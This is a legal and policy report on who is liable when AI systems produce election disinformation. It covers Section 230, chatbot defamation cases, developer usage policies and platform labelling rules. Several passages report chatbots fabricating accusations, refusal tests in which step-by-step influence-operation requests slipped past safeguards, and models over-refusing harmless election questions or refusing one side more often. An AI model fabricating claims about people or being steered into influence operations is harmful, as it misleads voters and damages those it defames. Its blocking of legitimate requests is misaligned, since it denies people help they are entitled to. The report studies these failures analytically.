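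Many lawyers think that Section 230 doesn't cover a chatbot's answers. Ryan Calo, a law professor, told the Daily Journal that OpenAI is the publisher of what ChatGPT writes. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar during a Supreme Court argument, according to GZERO Media. Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, who wrote the statute, said in 2023 that they opposed extending it to chatbots, according to the Brown Political Review. Developers might reply that a model only remixes what other people wrote in its training data. According to another Daily Journal article, that defense should fail if the false claim didn't exist anywhere until the chatbot produced it.

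The argument against holding the company liable is that the model follows the user's instructions. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter point out that generated content depends on the user's input, and that the tool works the same way for lawful and unlawful purposes. Courts have protected other "neutral" tools for that reason. The argument is strongest if the volunteer supplied the false claim and asked for 50,000 versions of it. It is much weaker if the volunteer asked only for criticism of the candidate and the model made up a bribe, because the request was lawful and the model added the unlawful part.

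*Bouck v. Meta Platforms* tested both arguments. Investors said that scammers had lured them with ads on Facebook and Instagram, and that Meta's generative AI had produced some of the text and images. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He cited an experiment in which a Reuters journalist asked Meta's ad tool for an ad about making 10% a week, and the tool added promises of its own, including "steady weekly income with our proven system". Meta argued that its tools were neutral, but Seeborg answered that Section 230 lets a service structure the information users provide, not create it.

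He dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms* the same day. The plaintiffs in that case complained that Meta's algorithms had promoted scam ads, but scammers had written the ads, and Section 230 still protected Meta's promotion of them. Under these rulings, Section 230 would protect X when it hosts or recommends the volunteer's posts, but perhaps not if Grok, X's own AI model, had written them.

*Bouck* is a limited precedent. Seeborg ruled only on the investors' allegations, and in June he dismissed their case because a federal securities statute barred it, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*. That statute has nothing to do with elections, so a candidate could still use his reasoning about Section 230. Crowell & Moring describes the lower courts' conclusions as varied, but the rulings are easier to reconcile than that suggests, because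 the one it cites in favour of protection, *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), concerned AI that moderated other people's posts and didn't write any.

No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a model composes. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit weakened the protection for everyone who has it by ruling that Section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt objected in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) that the statute's main benefit was ending weak cases early, before they became expensive. Congress could settle the AI question directly. Senator Josh Hawley proposed in 2023 to exclude generative AI from Section 230, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the bill, according to Fortune (2025).

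### Defamation suits over chatbot answers

Even without Section 230, the developer has the ordinary defences to a defamation claim, which have been more important so far. The First Amendment requires a plaintiff to prove some degree of fault. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a private person seeking compensation generally has to show at least negligence, meaning that the speaker failed to take reasonable care. A public official, public figure or candidate must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that particular people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice.

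Mark Walters, a radio host and gun rights advocate, brought the first major case of this kind to reach judgment. A journalist named Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrongly answered that the suit accused Walters of embezzlement. Riehl found the answer suspicious and established within 90 minutes that it was false. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI on three grounds, which Goldman sets out in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*:

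- A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had repeatedly warned him about errors.
- Walters showed neither negligence nor actual malice. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot known to invent things, but the court replied that this would amount to liability without fault.
- Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual damages. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

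The first ground would help a developer much less in the worked example, because voters who read the volunteer's posts saw no warning about AI errors and had no particular reason to doubt what they read. The candidate would first have to show that the developer published the claim to those voters, since the volunteer decided to post it. But under traditional defamation law, the original speaker can be responsible for repetition that could reasonably be expected, and a company that sells an AI agent for posting text should expect the agent to post text.

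The candidate would probably lose on the second ground. OpenAI knew that its model made mistakes in general, but actual malice required proof that it knew these particular statements were false or likely to be false (Loeb & Loeb, 2025). OpenAI's expert also testified that the company's efforts to reduce errors led the industry, and no one contradicted that testimony. Goldman doubts that the case decides much, because the plaintiff's case was so weak. He also notes that a dominant company effectively sets the industry standard by which a court will judge it, which could leave smaller developers more exposed to liability.

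The conservative activist Robby Starbuck has sued two developers. He sued Meta in April 2025 over statements by its chatbot, including that he had taken part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. They settled that August, and Starbuck agreed to advise Meta on political bias and invented facts, according to 蕃新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese survey of such disputes. They didn't disclose a sum. The settlement sets no precedent, but it suggests that someone with a large audience can get a developer to negotiate without proving anything in court.

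His suit against Google has gone further. It lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including invented accusations of rape and an invented criminal record. Google asked a Delaware court to dismiss the case for three reasons, none of which was Section 230. Judge Meghan Adams (2026) rejected all three on July 24 in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*.

The main difference from the Walters case was that Starbuck had given Google notice. He had complained publicly to Google in 2023 and 2024, and its legal department received two letters from him in the two weeks before the first of the 22 statements. Adams thought it possible that the letters identified the same falsehoods and reached people who could have corrected them but did not, which would be evidence of actual malice. She also refused to rule out Starbuck's claim that Google had deliberately engineered its AI to harm him, although his evidence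 for this was the AI's own output.

The ruling only allows the case to continue. At this stage, Delaware courts require only that a claim be possible, not probable, and Starbuck will still have to show what the letters contained and who at Google acted on them. But the ruling gives a candidate a practical reason to write to a developer as soon as its chatbot repeats a false claim, quoting the exact words and enclosing evidence. In the worked example, nobody wrote to the developer, and the volunteer's agent could have finished posting before anyone had time to.

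A pending Minnesota case could apply a standard that is easier for plaintiffs to meet. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google over an AI summary that said the state's attorney general was suing the company. In January 2026 a federal judge returned the case to state court because Google had moved it too late, and no ruling on the defamation claim had surfaced by mid-November. If the court treats Wolf River as a private plaintiff, the company may need to prove only negligence. A win would matter to other businesses, but a candidate couldn't rely on the same standard.

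### Product liability, aiding and abetting, and consumer protection

Some plaintiffs avoid defamation law by arguing that a chatbot is a defective product. Megan Garcia made this argument after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots from Character Technologies. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, she blamed the design of the service. Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer, sued xAI in January 2026 over sexual deepfakes of her that she said Grok had made. Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?* discusses her case as an example of defective-design liability.

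Product liability is a poor fit for a candidate's claim because it mainly compensates people for physical injuries and property damage, not for a lost election. A court would also likely view the claim as defamation under another name. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court required a public figure to prove actual malice even though he was suing for emotional distress, because the harm came from what the publication said about him. A candidate might do better by challenging a feature unrelated to the model's words, such as an AI agent's ability to run 200 accounts without checking who controls them. The candidate would still have to show that the feature caused a kind of harm the law compensates.

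To be liable for aiding and abetting, a company must have helped somebody else commit a wrong while knowing what that person was doing. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. The companies knew that the group used their services, and their algorithms recommended its posts. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the companies, holding that liability required conscious and culpable participation in the attack and that offering the same service to everybody wasn't enough. *Taamneh* interpreted a federal terrorism statute, but the Court drew on general legal principles that other judges also use.

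Seeborg was more willing to find knowledge in *Bouck*, under California law, because Meta had reviewed scam ads so absurd that anyone who glanced at them would have suspected fraud. Meta replied that software did the reviewing, which Seeborg found "confounding" because Meta had chosen to use software. He even thought Meta might have acquired knowledge when a scammer typed the request for an ad. Tushnet objected that this approach punishes a company for having automated review instead of no review, and Goldman thought the court should have considered much more carefully when a machine "knows" something.

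Under Seeborg's reasoning, a developer could be at risk if a user typed "invent a bribery story about this candidate" and the model produced one, because the request itself shows that the story is false. An ordinary request for attack messages doesn't show that any resulting claim will be false, and a false claim about a vote or a donation isn't absurd on its face. The volunteer's ignorance also protects the developer here, since there may be no defamation to aid if the volunteer didn't act with actual malice.

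Consumer protection law lets a state sue a company for misleading the public about its product, without proving that the company knew about any particular output. Virginia and Oregon sued Elon Musk's AI companies under such laws in November 2026, according to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026). Both states allege that the companies misled consumers about safeguards against sexual deepfakes. Oregon also alleges that offering Grok with inadequate safeguards was itself an unlawful trade practice. Texas sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection laws in October, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

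A state could bring a similar case about elections if a developer advertised that its model would never imitate a candidate, and the model did so whenever somebody asked. The developer's usage policy alone might not support such a case, because Seeborg read Meta's terms as imposing duties on its users, not as a promise that Meta would stop every violation. Any penalty would normally go to the state, so the imitated candidate would gain little beyond safer software in the next election.

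Developers can also use those terms against their customers. In July 2026 xAI sued a user for the first time, accusing a South Carolina man of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, while other plaintiffs were suing xAI over what Grok produces (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). A developer that had to pay a defamed candidate could likewise try to recover the money from the volunteer, but few volunteers could pay.

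### Whether the output is speech, and whose

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words from Garcia's lawsuit. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, saying she wasn't prepared to treat the output as speech at that stage. But she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, which took Garcia's side, called the decision the most significant challenge yet to Silicon Valley's way of developing AI. The decision was a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, and no higher court reviewed it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

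The speech rights of at least three parties could be at stake: the user who asks for the text, the developer who trained the model, and the reader. The user's claim is the strongest for campaign content. A candidate who orders a speech from a model, edits it and delivers it is speaking as much as one who hires a speechwriter. The volunteer, who never read most of the posts, had less to do with the words but still chose the subject and the side. The developer chooses how the model behaves in general, and some of those choices are plainly editorial, but none of its employees decided to say anything about this candidate.

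Conway's doubt would therefore make less difference to election laws than it seems. Even if the output isn't the developer's speech, a law that forbade models to write attack ads would still restrict the people who want to publish or read them. Otherwise a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor. Courts have more room to uphold restrictions on other kinds of content. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to block Minnesota's ban on sexually explicit AI deepfakes, which a Musk company had challenged, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026).

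A developer's two best defences could weaken each other, because Section 230 covers only content from someone else, while the First Amendment argument is strongest if the output is the company's own expression. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that this is why OpenAI did not mention Section 230 in the Walters case, which it won on ordinary defamation law. According to Lawler, OpenAI has since invoked Section 230 against the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after discussing suicide with ChatGPT. It has also raised the First Amendment in a suit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, and Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* describes the plaintiff's answer. A developer can partly avoid the conflict by relying on the rights of users and readers, as Conway allowed.

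Even if a court treats the output as protected speech, a candidate who can prove the necessary fault can still sue for defamation.

### Why nobody may have the required state of mind

The candidate's main problem is the same in defamation law and in most state deepfake laws. It arises in four steps:

1. The candidate must find a person who knew that the claim was false or was reckless about it. Under *St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968), recklessness means that the person had serious doubts about the claim and published it anyway.
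2. The volunteer didn't check the claim, which is careless but not reckless, and someone who never saw the claim can't have doubted it.
3. The model produced the claim, but it isn't a legal person, and the law has no accepted way to decide what it knew.
4. The developer's employees never saw the claim either. They knew that the model sometimes invents facts, but not that it had invented this one.

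The candidate can't establish a guilty mind by combining the volunteer's decision to post, the model's false output and the employees' general knowledge. A human ghostwriter who made up the bribe would have known it was a lie and could be sued, but because a model generated the claim, nobody knew it was false.

The second step is the easiest to attack. Under *St. Amant*, a jury may infer recklessness if, for example, a speaker has obvious reasons to doubt the source. The candidate could argue that anyone who publishes 50,000 unread statements from a chatbot that warns about its own errors has such reasons. Deliberately avoiding the truth also counts, so a message such as "don't show me the posts, I'd rather not know" would be very damaging. The volunteer could answer that most of what a chatbot writes is accurate, and that knowing it can make mistakes isn't the same as seriously doubting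 a particular statement. The Georgia court used much the same reasoning in OpenAI's favour, so the volunteer would probably win unless the candidate had more evidence.

Courts are unlikely to treat the AI agent as the wrongdoer. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered a similar question under the federal computer hacking law and concluded that a person, not the AI agent, does the "accessing". Techdirt observed that the hard part is working out which person, and the court's conclusion also doesn't establish what that person knew.

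### Four ways to fill the gap

Lawmakers could replace the actual malice standard with negligence. The candidate would then need to show only that the volunteer should have checked, or that the developer should have tested its model better. For claims about candidates, this would conflict with *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which established the actual malice rule so that critics of officials wouldn't have to guarantee every fact. A volunteer with an accurate but complicated story about a candidate's finances might decide not to risk a lawsuit. Developers could reduce their own risk simply by making their models refuse to discuss allegations of misconduct by candidates, true or not.

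Liability after notice fits existing law better. A developer or user who receives proof that a claim is false, and then produces it again, looks much more like someone acting with actual malice. A complaint without proof shouldn't be enough, because politicians also deny true reports. If it were, campaigns would send developers long lists of true but damaging claims, and the easiest response would be to block them all. Partly for that reason, a federal appeals court rejected notice-based liability for online services under Section 230 in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997). Requiring the candidate to identify the exact statement and supply evidence would reduce the blocking of true claims. Even then, notice would come too late for the first 50,000 posts. Courts generally judge actual malice as of the time a statement is published, so leaving old posts online might not count, but having the agent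 publish more of them would.

Strict liability would make the developer pay for any false and damaging claim its model made, however careful the developer had been. It would compensate the candidate and give developers the strongest reason to reduce errors. The Georgia court warned that under such a rule a developer "could not operate a large language model like ChatGPT at all" without facing liability for every mistake. *Gertz* rules it out for defamation. The loss to lawful speech would be the largest of the four, because no developer can check every political statement its model might make, and small campaigns that can't afford writers would lose the most.

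The last option is to attribute the output to whoever deploys the model, as if that person had written it. A California law that took effect in January 2026 moves in this direction. Under it, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, so the volunteer can't blame the agent for the posts. But the law leaves other defences in place, including the lack of a required state of mind, so the candidate would still have to prove what the volunteer knew. A stronger rule would treat the deployer as knowing everything in the text. That would be close to strict liability for ordinary people, who are less able than a developer to pay damages or hire a lawyer. It would also deter supporters from using AI even to translate or tidy up honest messages.

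Combining attribution with notice seems the most defensible approach for now. It would identify who is responsible, allow for honest mistakes, and let a candidate stop a user or developer who keeps repeating a proven falsehood. It wouldn't compensate the candidate for a single burst of posts made before anyone complained, but it is hard to design a rule that would under current constitutional law.

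### Models that anyone can download

All of these proposals work differently for open-weight models. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computer or rented servers. When a volunteer uses a chatbot on a company's website, the company can keep records, refuse requests and suspend the account. If the volunteer runs a downloaded model instead, the company may never know that the volunteer is using it.

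Each copy of the model includes its built-in safeguards, but the user can remove many of them with some additional training and can switch off any separate filter. If the developer later releases a safer version, users don't have to install it. A court could order the developer to stop distributing the old version, but that would not affect copies already in circulation.

The Starbuck cases show why control over a model matters. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) notes that the Meta chatbot Starbuck sued over runs on Llama, a family of models that Meta has also released for download. Meta could correct its own chatbot after his complaint, but not every copy of Llama. Google faced a similar problem in late 2025, when Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee, complained that its open-weight model Gemma had generated a false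 rape allegation against her. Google withdrew Gemma from the website where people could try it, but anyone who had downloaded the model could still ask it the same question.

Liability after notice therefore makes little sense for the original developer of an open-weight model, because it can't act on the notice. It makes more sense for a company that runs the model as a service, since that company can block a claim or close an account. When the volunteer runs the model at home, no such company is involved, and only the volunteer and the platforms that carry the posts can stop the posts.

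A law could instead make developers liable for releasing the weights. That would give them a reason to test a model more carefully first, but a developer that had to pay for every later misuse would probably stop releasing weights. This would largely hurt lawful users. Researchers use open-weight models to study how AI behaves, and a small campaign may prefer one because it can keep its strategy and voter data off an outside company's servers. Some developers are also abroad, where a US judgment is hard to enforce.

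## What AI companies and social platforms prohibit, and how they enforce it

A volunteer who uses a chatbot on a company's website, instead of a downloaded model, has to accept the company's terms, which often prohibit much more than the law does. OpenAI's rules forbid the volunteer's 50,000 messages even if they are entirely true. The social networks that carry the posts have their own rules on fake accounts and AI labels. Reporting the posts to these companies is probably the candidate's quickest remedy, but the companies decide whether to act.

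### How developers' rules have changed since 2023

In 2023 OpenAI banned several campaign uses of its models, including writing campaign material in bulk and aiming it at particular demographic groups. The Washington Post tested ChatGPT that August and found that it still wrote targeted messages, including one urging suburban women in their forties to vote for Donald Trump.

OpenAI first acted against a political chatbot in January 2024, when it cut off Delphi, the start-up that had built the Dean Phillips imitation for a super PAC, according to The Verge Today's *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. The super PAC reportedly planned to try again with an open-source model, which OpenAI couldn't switch off.

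Anthropic has relaxed its rules on political use since the 2024 election, when it prohibited all political campaigning and lobbying with its chatbot, Claude, according to *U.S. elections readiness* (2024). Users complained that this also blocked policy research, civic education and ordinary political writing. From September 15, 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) therefore replaced the ban with narrower prohibitions on deceptive or disruptive uses and on targeting voters. The current policy took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. It no longer specifically bans voter targeting.

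OpenAI still prohibits "political campaigning". Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, don't define the term, but a separate help-centre article, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, limits it to producing or distributing "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The article allows ChatGPT to help with a stump speech, though someone who read only the policy would conclude otherwise. It also allows brainstorming slogans, summarising polls and preparing internal memos. Bernard (2026), in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, pointed out a similar mismatch between the formal ban and the company's election statement.

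The same article forbids individualised campaign messages "even if a human reviews them before they are sent". It also forbids using OpenAI's models to decide which voters get which messages, or to run a campaign chatbot that talks to the public. These restrictions apply to everyone, including a volunteer with no link to a campaign. OpenAI says it wants to give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. It doesn't say how many messages count as "scaled", so it is unclear whether a user who generates and publishes a single attack post breaks the rule.

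### The current policies compared

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* concentrates on deception. Most of the relevant clauses in Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) apply only if the user means to deceive. xAI, the developer of Grok, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) has no section on elections, so a candidate would have to rely on the general rules.

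| Developer and date of policy | Campaign messages | Tailored persuasion | Impersonating candidates | Automated posting | False voting information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Bans them at scale; allows help with speeches and internal work | Bans individualised messages for distribution | Bans impersonation, and likenesses used without consent that could pass as real | Bans automated distribution of campaign messages | Bans election interference and efforts to discourage voting |
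| Anthropic, November 2026 | Allows them if they aren't deceptive | No specific ban | Bans fabricated statements, endorsements and undisclosed synthetic media | Bans mass messages to voters that hide their artificial origin, and fake accounts | Bans it, along with deception that suppresses turnout |
| Google, December 2024 | No specific ban | No specific ban | Bans it if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Bans spam | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes if meant to deceive |
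| xAI, August 2026 | No specific ban | No specific ban | Bans deceptive impersonation and fabricated endorsements | Bans spam and fake accounts | Only general bans on fabrication and misrepresentation |

The volunteer would break OpenAI's rules by generating the 50,000 messages, even before posting any of them. Writing tailored messages with Claude wouldn't in itself break Anthropic's rules, but posting them from 200 accounts that posed as separate people would, because Anthropic forbids using fake accounts to mislead people about how widely others hold a view. Few other rules cover this deception, which is the main one in the worked example. The FEC's disclaimer rules and the state deepfake laws do not.

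The false claim would be a separate violation. Anthropic prohibits generating or spreading false or misleading information about candidates, and the clause doesn't require the user to know it is false. The volunteer could therefore lose access to Claude for a claim that would probably not support a defamation suit. Under Google's policy, the volunteer could argue that they didn't intend to deceive anyone about the candidate, although hiding the posts' origin would be harder to excuse.

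Anthropic also makes users responsible for what their AI agents do through browsers and connected services. This contract settles whether someone can blame the agent for a post, but only between Anthropic and its customer. Courts are still working out the same question.

The differences also affect ordinary campaign businesses. A service like Convos that used an OpenAI model to text voters would break OpenAI's rule against public campaign chatbots, even if it immediately disclosed that it was an AI. Anthropic's rules would permit such a service if it was truthful and told voters at the start that they were talking to an AI. That disclosure would also satisfy California's bot law, so OpenAI's rule is stricter than the law.

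Meta has published less about its own models. Bernard found that Meta's statement on the 2026 elections didn't mention safeguards for its Meta AI chatbot or its Llama models. Llama's *Acceptable Use Policy* does prohibit creating or promoting disinformation, and it provides an email address for reporting violations. Because people can run Llama on their own computers, Meta would usually depend on someone else to notice the misuse and identify the model used.

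Some smaller developers have election rules as well. According to Bernard, ElevenLabs, Mistral and Snap do, and Perplexity bans campaign use outright.

### What the developers did for the 2026 midterms

In March 2026 Senator Mark Warner asked technology companies to do more to prevent deceptive election content. OpenAI and Anthropic published detailed plans, and both arranged to send voters to information from Democracy Works, a non-profit that collects voting rules and deadlines from election officials. These referrals are probably the most useful protection against a chatbot inventing a polling date, because they don't depend on recognising malicious users.

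OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes a change to image generation in October. If someone asks for a picture of election interference, or one that might discourage voting, the model produces a cartoon-like illustration instead of a realistic image. Users can still satirize ballot stuffing, but the result is harder to pass off as evidence. OpenAI also refused political advertising in ChatGPT for the election cycle.

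The same statement supports the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act. Bernard observed that neither of the two bills OpenAI endorsed appears to place any burden on the companies whose models make the content. A developer gives up little by supporting a law that holds only its customers liable, though that doesn't make the bills bad.

Google's plans cover its search engine and advertising more than Gemini, its chatbot. Google's *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* promises official voting data, live results and invisible watermarks on AI-made media. In June, Bernard found nothing in Google's election material about how the company would stop people from using Gemini or its image and video tools to make deceptive content. He also found no clear election policy at xAI, and cited a newspaper report that its chatbot Grok would readily endorse candidates.

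Members of Congress could do little except complain. The *Meta Election Integrity Letter* (2026), which Rep. Kevin Mullin's office sent to Meta in August, said that deepfakes of midterm candidates were "circulating as standard campaign content" and cited incidents in the Senate races in Texas and Georgia.

### How often chatbots refuse

Early tests found weak safeguards. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Chan and colleagues, 2024) reviews several of them. In one test, ChatGPT produced content for 98 of 100 false narratives, and Google's chatbot at the time did so for 80. In another, three image generators accepted more than 85% of misleading requests.

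Williams and colleagues then ran a larger test, using 2,200 malicious requests that covered each stage of a disinformation operation in Britain, from false news articles to the social media accounts that would spread them. Some requests involved false voting dates or invented accusations against members of Parliament. Most of the 13 models broadly complied. The few that refused also turned down harmless questions about elections, and they were more likely to refuse when asked for a right-wing perspective.

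Those models date from 2019 to 2024, so the results are weak evidence about current chatbots. They still show why a refusal rate is a poor measure of safety by itself. A model that refuses everything about elections will score perfectly on malicious requests but be useless to voters, and a model that refuses one side more often puts that side at a disadvantage.

Anthropic's newer tests count both answering harmful requests and refusing legitimate ones as mistakes. *An update on our election safeguards*, which the company published in April 2026, reports on 300 harmful requests, each paired with a legitimate one, such as a request to write campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time, making about one mistake in 600 requests.

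The models did less well in longer conversations. When testers simulated an influence operation step by step, Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. These figures are a better guide to how the models would handle a determined user, because the requests that make up a harmful project can each look innocent on their own. The tests did not include the monitoring that deployed models have.

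Anthropic also tested whether its models could plan and run an influence operation on their own. Its latest models at the time refused nearly every task with safeguards and safety training in place, but without them, Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half. Anthropic judged that these models would still need substantial human direction, but it has since released stronger ones.

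This testing might not catch the volunteer's false claim. A model with a perfect score for refusing misinformation requests could still invent the claim when answering a legitimate request, which would be a failure of accuracy.

### Differences between languages and elections

A company can also apply its safeguards unevenly. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, audited Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT and Gemini in ten languages around the 2024 elections for the European Parliament and the US presidency. They asked each chatbot the same question repeatedly while changing one element, such as replacing "EU election" with "US election", and recorded whether it answered or gave a standard refusal. They repeated questions because a chatbot may respond differently to the same wording.

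A developer can restrict a model by training it to respond differently or by adding a separate filter that blocks the answer. Copilot's page code indicated that Microsoft had added such a filter for election questions in May 2024. Stanusch and colleagues measured these blocks and found major inconsistencies between languages. Whether voters were protected from wrong answers, and whether they could get correct ones, therefore depended partly on the language they used.

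Blocking election questions avoids some errors, but it also keeps voters from getting correct answers. Google's Gemini refused at least some election questions in July 2024, but Bernard found it answering them in June 2026. Google last modified its written policy on generative AI in December 2024, so a user couldn't learn from it when or why the chatbot's behaviour changed.

### AI labels on ads and ordinary posts

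Google announced in September 2023 that it would require labels on political ads that use AI, and Meta announced a similar rule in November, according to Fortune (2023). Both rules require the advertiser to declare AI use. The developer of the AI tool has no role, even if it could identify its own output more reliably than the advertiser would.

Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics* requires a declaration if an ad contains a realistic image, video or recording, made or edited with AI, that shows any of the following:

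- a real person saying or doing something they didn't say or do
- a realistic-looking person who doesn't exist, or an event that didn't happen
- an event that allegedly did happen, if the image or recording of it isn't genuine

Meta's disclosure rule also covers footage of a real event that was altered with AI. If Meta finds that an advertiser failed to declare AI use, it rejects the ad, and repeated failures can lead to further penalties.

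Meta has narrowed this rule. It used to cover anything "digitally created or altered" and now covers content made or edited with "third-party generative AI tools". On its face, the rule no longer requires a campaign to disclose a fake made with ordinary editing software. It also leaves out content made with Meta's own AI tools, which Meta is well placed to identify.

Since June 1, 2026, Meta has also used automated detection to find AI-made ads. It puts an "AI Info" label on these ads in a panel that viewers open through the ad's three-dot menu. Few viewers are likely to open it. The label is useful to a journalist or an opposing campaign, but it wouldn't satisfy a state law that requires a visible notice on the ad itself.

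The rules for ordinary posts are looser. Meta (2026) requires people to label realistic AI-made video and audio, and may penalise them if they don't, but it doesn't list still pictures. If the volunteer's agent posted the fake photograph of the candidate taking an envelope of cash, nobody would have to declare it unless somebody turned the post into an ad. Meta might still label the picture if it detected signs that an AI tool had made it.

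Google's test for political ads resembles California's. According to Frankfurt Kurnit, a US law firm, advertisers have to declare synthetic or altered content that is consequential to the claims in the ad. In *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026), Google reminded election advertisers to tick a box marked "Altered or synthetic content" and warned all advertisers that using its label settings doesn't guarantee legal compliance.

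For ads in general, Google usually puts its AI notice behind a menu, as Meta does, but it adds a visible one in the European Union, India and New York. Frankfurt Kurnit explains that Google does this to comply with local rules requiring such notices.

YouTube, which Google owns, requires disclosure of realistic synthetic content in videos as well as ads. TikTok banned paid political advertising in 2019 and began requiring labels on realistic AI-made content in 2023. Because campaigns can't buy ads on TikTok, their material appears as ordinary posts, and whoever posts it has to add any required label.

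X resumed selling political ads in the United States in 2023. X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* explains that the company combined its rules on spam, impersonation and synthetic media into one "Authenticity" policy without changing their wording. The synthetic media rule targets deceptive content that may cause harm and doesn't impose a general duty to label AI content. X does mark some videos itself, including Derrick Van Orden's Grok-made attacks on Rebecca Cooke.

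The volunteer's text posts fall outside nearly all these label rules, and the platforms' rules on fake accounts fit better. Meta reports removing 200 networks of what it calls Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior since 2017. A platform can see things that a reader of one post can't, such as whether the same device controls all 200 accounts, and it can remove the accounts without first deciding whether the claim about the candidate is true.

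### What origin data can and cannot show

Platforms look for undeclared AI-made content partly by checking data that AI tools attach to files. The main standard for this data is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A C2PA record shows where a file came from and can include how someone edited it. The record is cryptographically signed, so software can detect whether someone later tampered with it.

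A valid record is good evidence that a particular tool made an image, but a missing one proves very little, because the image may come from a tool that doesn't use the standard or may have lost its record later. Bernard notes that OpenAI acknowledges in its guidance that a determined person can remove origin signals.

Watermarks are more durable than C2PA records. Google's SynthID changes an image in ways that people can't see but software can detect, and OpenAI began adding it to images in 2026 because it can survive a screenshot. OpenAI also uses C2PA records because they carry more information. It has released a tool that lets anyone check an image for signs that OpenAI's products made it, but a negative result doesn't rule out that another developer's model did.

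Even a perfect record wouldn't settle who is responsible. It might show that ChatGPT made the picture of the candidate on October 12, but it wouldn't normally identify the customer who asked for it or show whether the candidate ever took a bribe. A campaign can also attach a genuine record to a deceptive picture or put a false caption on an authentic photograph. Plain text is even harder to trace, because C2PA data is attached to a file and the words that an AI agent types into a social network have no such record.

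### A contract that voters can't enforce

Usage policies bind users by contract. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make the usage policy part of the agreement between the company and the user. The targeted candidate and the voters who read the posts aren't parties to that agreement. US courts generally let an outsider enforce a contract only if the parties meant to give the outsider that right, and nothing in these policies suggests that the companies did. Judge Seeborg's reading of Meta's terms in *Bouck* supports this conclusion.

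The candidate can therefore report the volunteer but can't force the developer to act. If the developer finds a violation, it usually restricts or closes the account. Anthropic lists warnings, limits, suspension and termination as possible penalties. OpenAI lets users appeal penalties, but its policy doesn't offer an appeal to the person a user attacked if OpenAI decides not to act.

The AI agent may also have published all 50,000 posts before the developer suspends the volunteer's account, and the developer can't delete them from social networks. Each platform can delete only the posts on its own site. The volunteer loses a subscription but can continue with another company's chatbot or a downloaded model, much as the super PAC planned to do after OpenAI cut off Delphi.

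A report can still have legal value as notice, as with Robby Starbuck's letters to Google, but a detailed letter would be much more useful than a vague complaint sent through a feedback button.

### The case for and against private rules

In *Synthetic Content, Real Regulations* (2024), campaign lawyers McCoy and Ovtchinnikova attribute the early ad rules to companies' worries about liability and their reputations. They also note the constitutional doubts about government bans. Those doubts are the best reason to value private rules. The First Amendment restricts the government, so a company's ban on deceptive but lawful ads doesn't have to pass strict scrutiny. The Supreme Court recognised in *Moody v. NetChoice* that a platform's choices about what to show can be protected speech.

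Meta blocks new political ads in the final week of a US campaign because opponents may not have time to answer a new claim. A state that banned all new political ads for a week would almost certainly lose in court, but Meta can block them on its own platforms by changing a setting. Meta still lets an ad continue if at least one person saw it before the deadline. Even with that exception, the rule addresses fakes released the night before an election more directly than any of the state laws that courts have blocked.

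Companies can also enforce their own rules quickly and apply them to text. A platform can remove a false voting date within minutes, while a complaint to the FEC can take months or years. A chatbot can prevent the harm entirely by refusing to write a message, which a court order can't do once the message is in voters' feeds.

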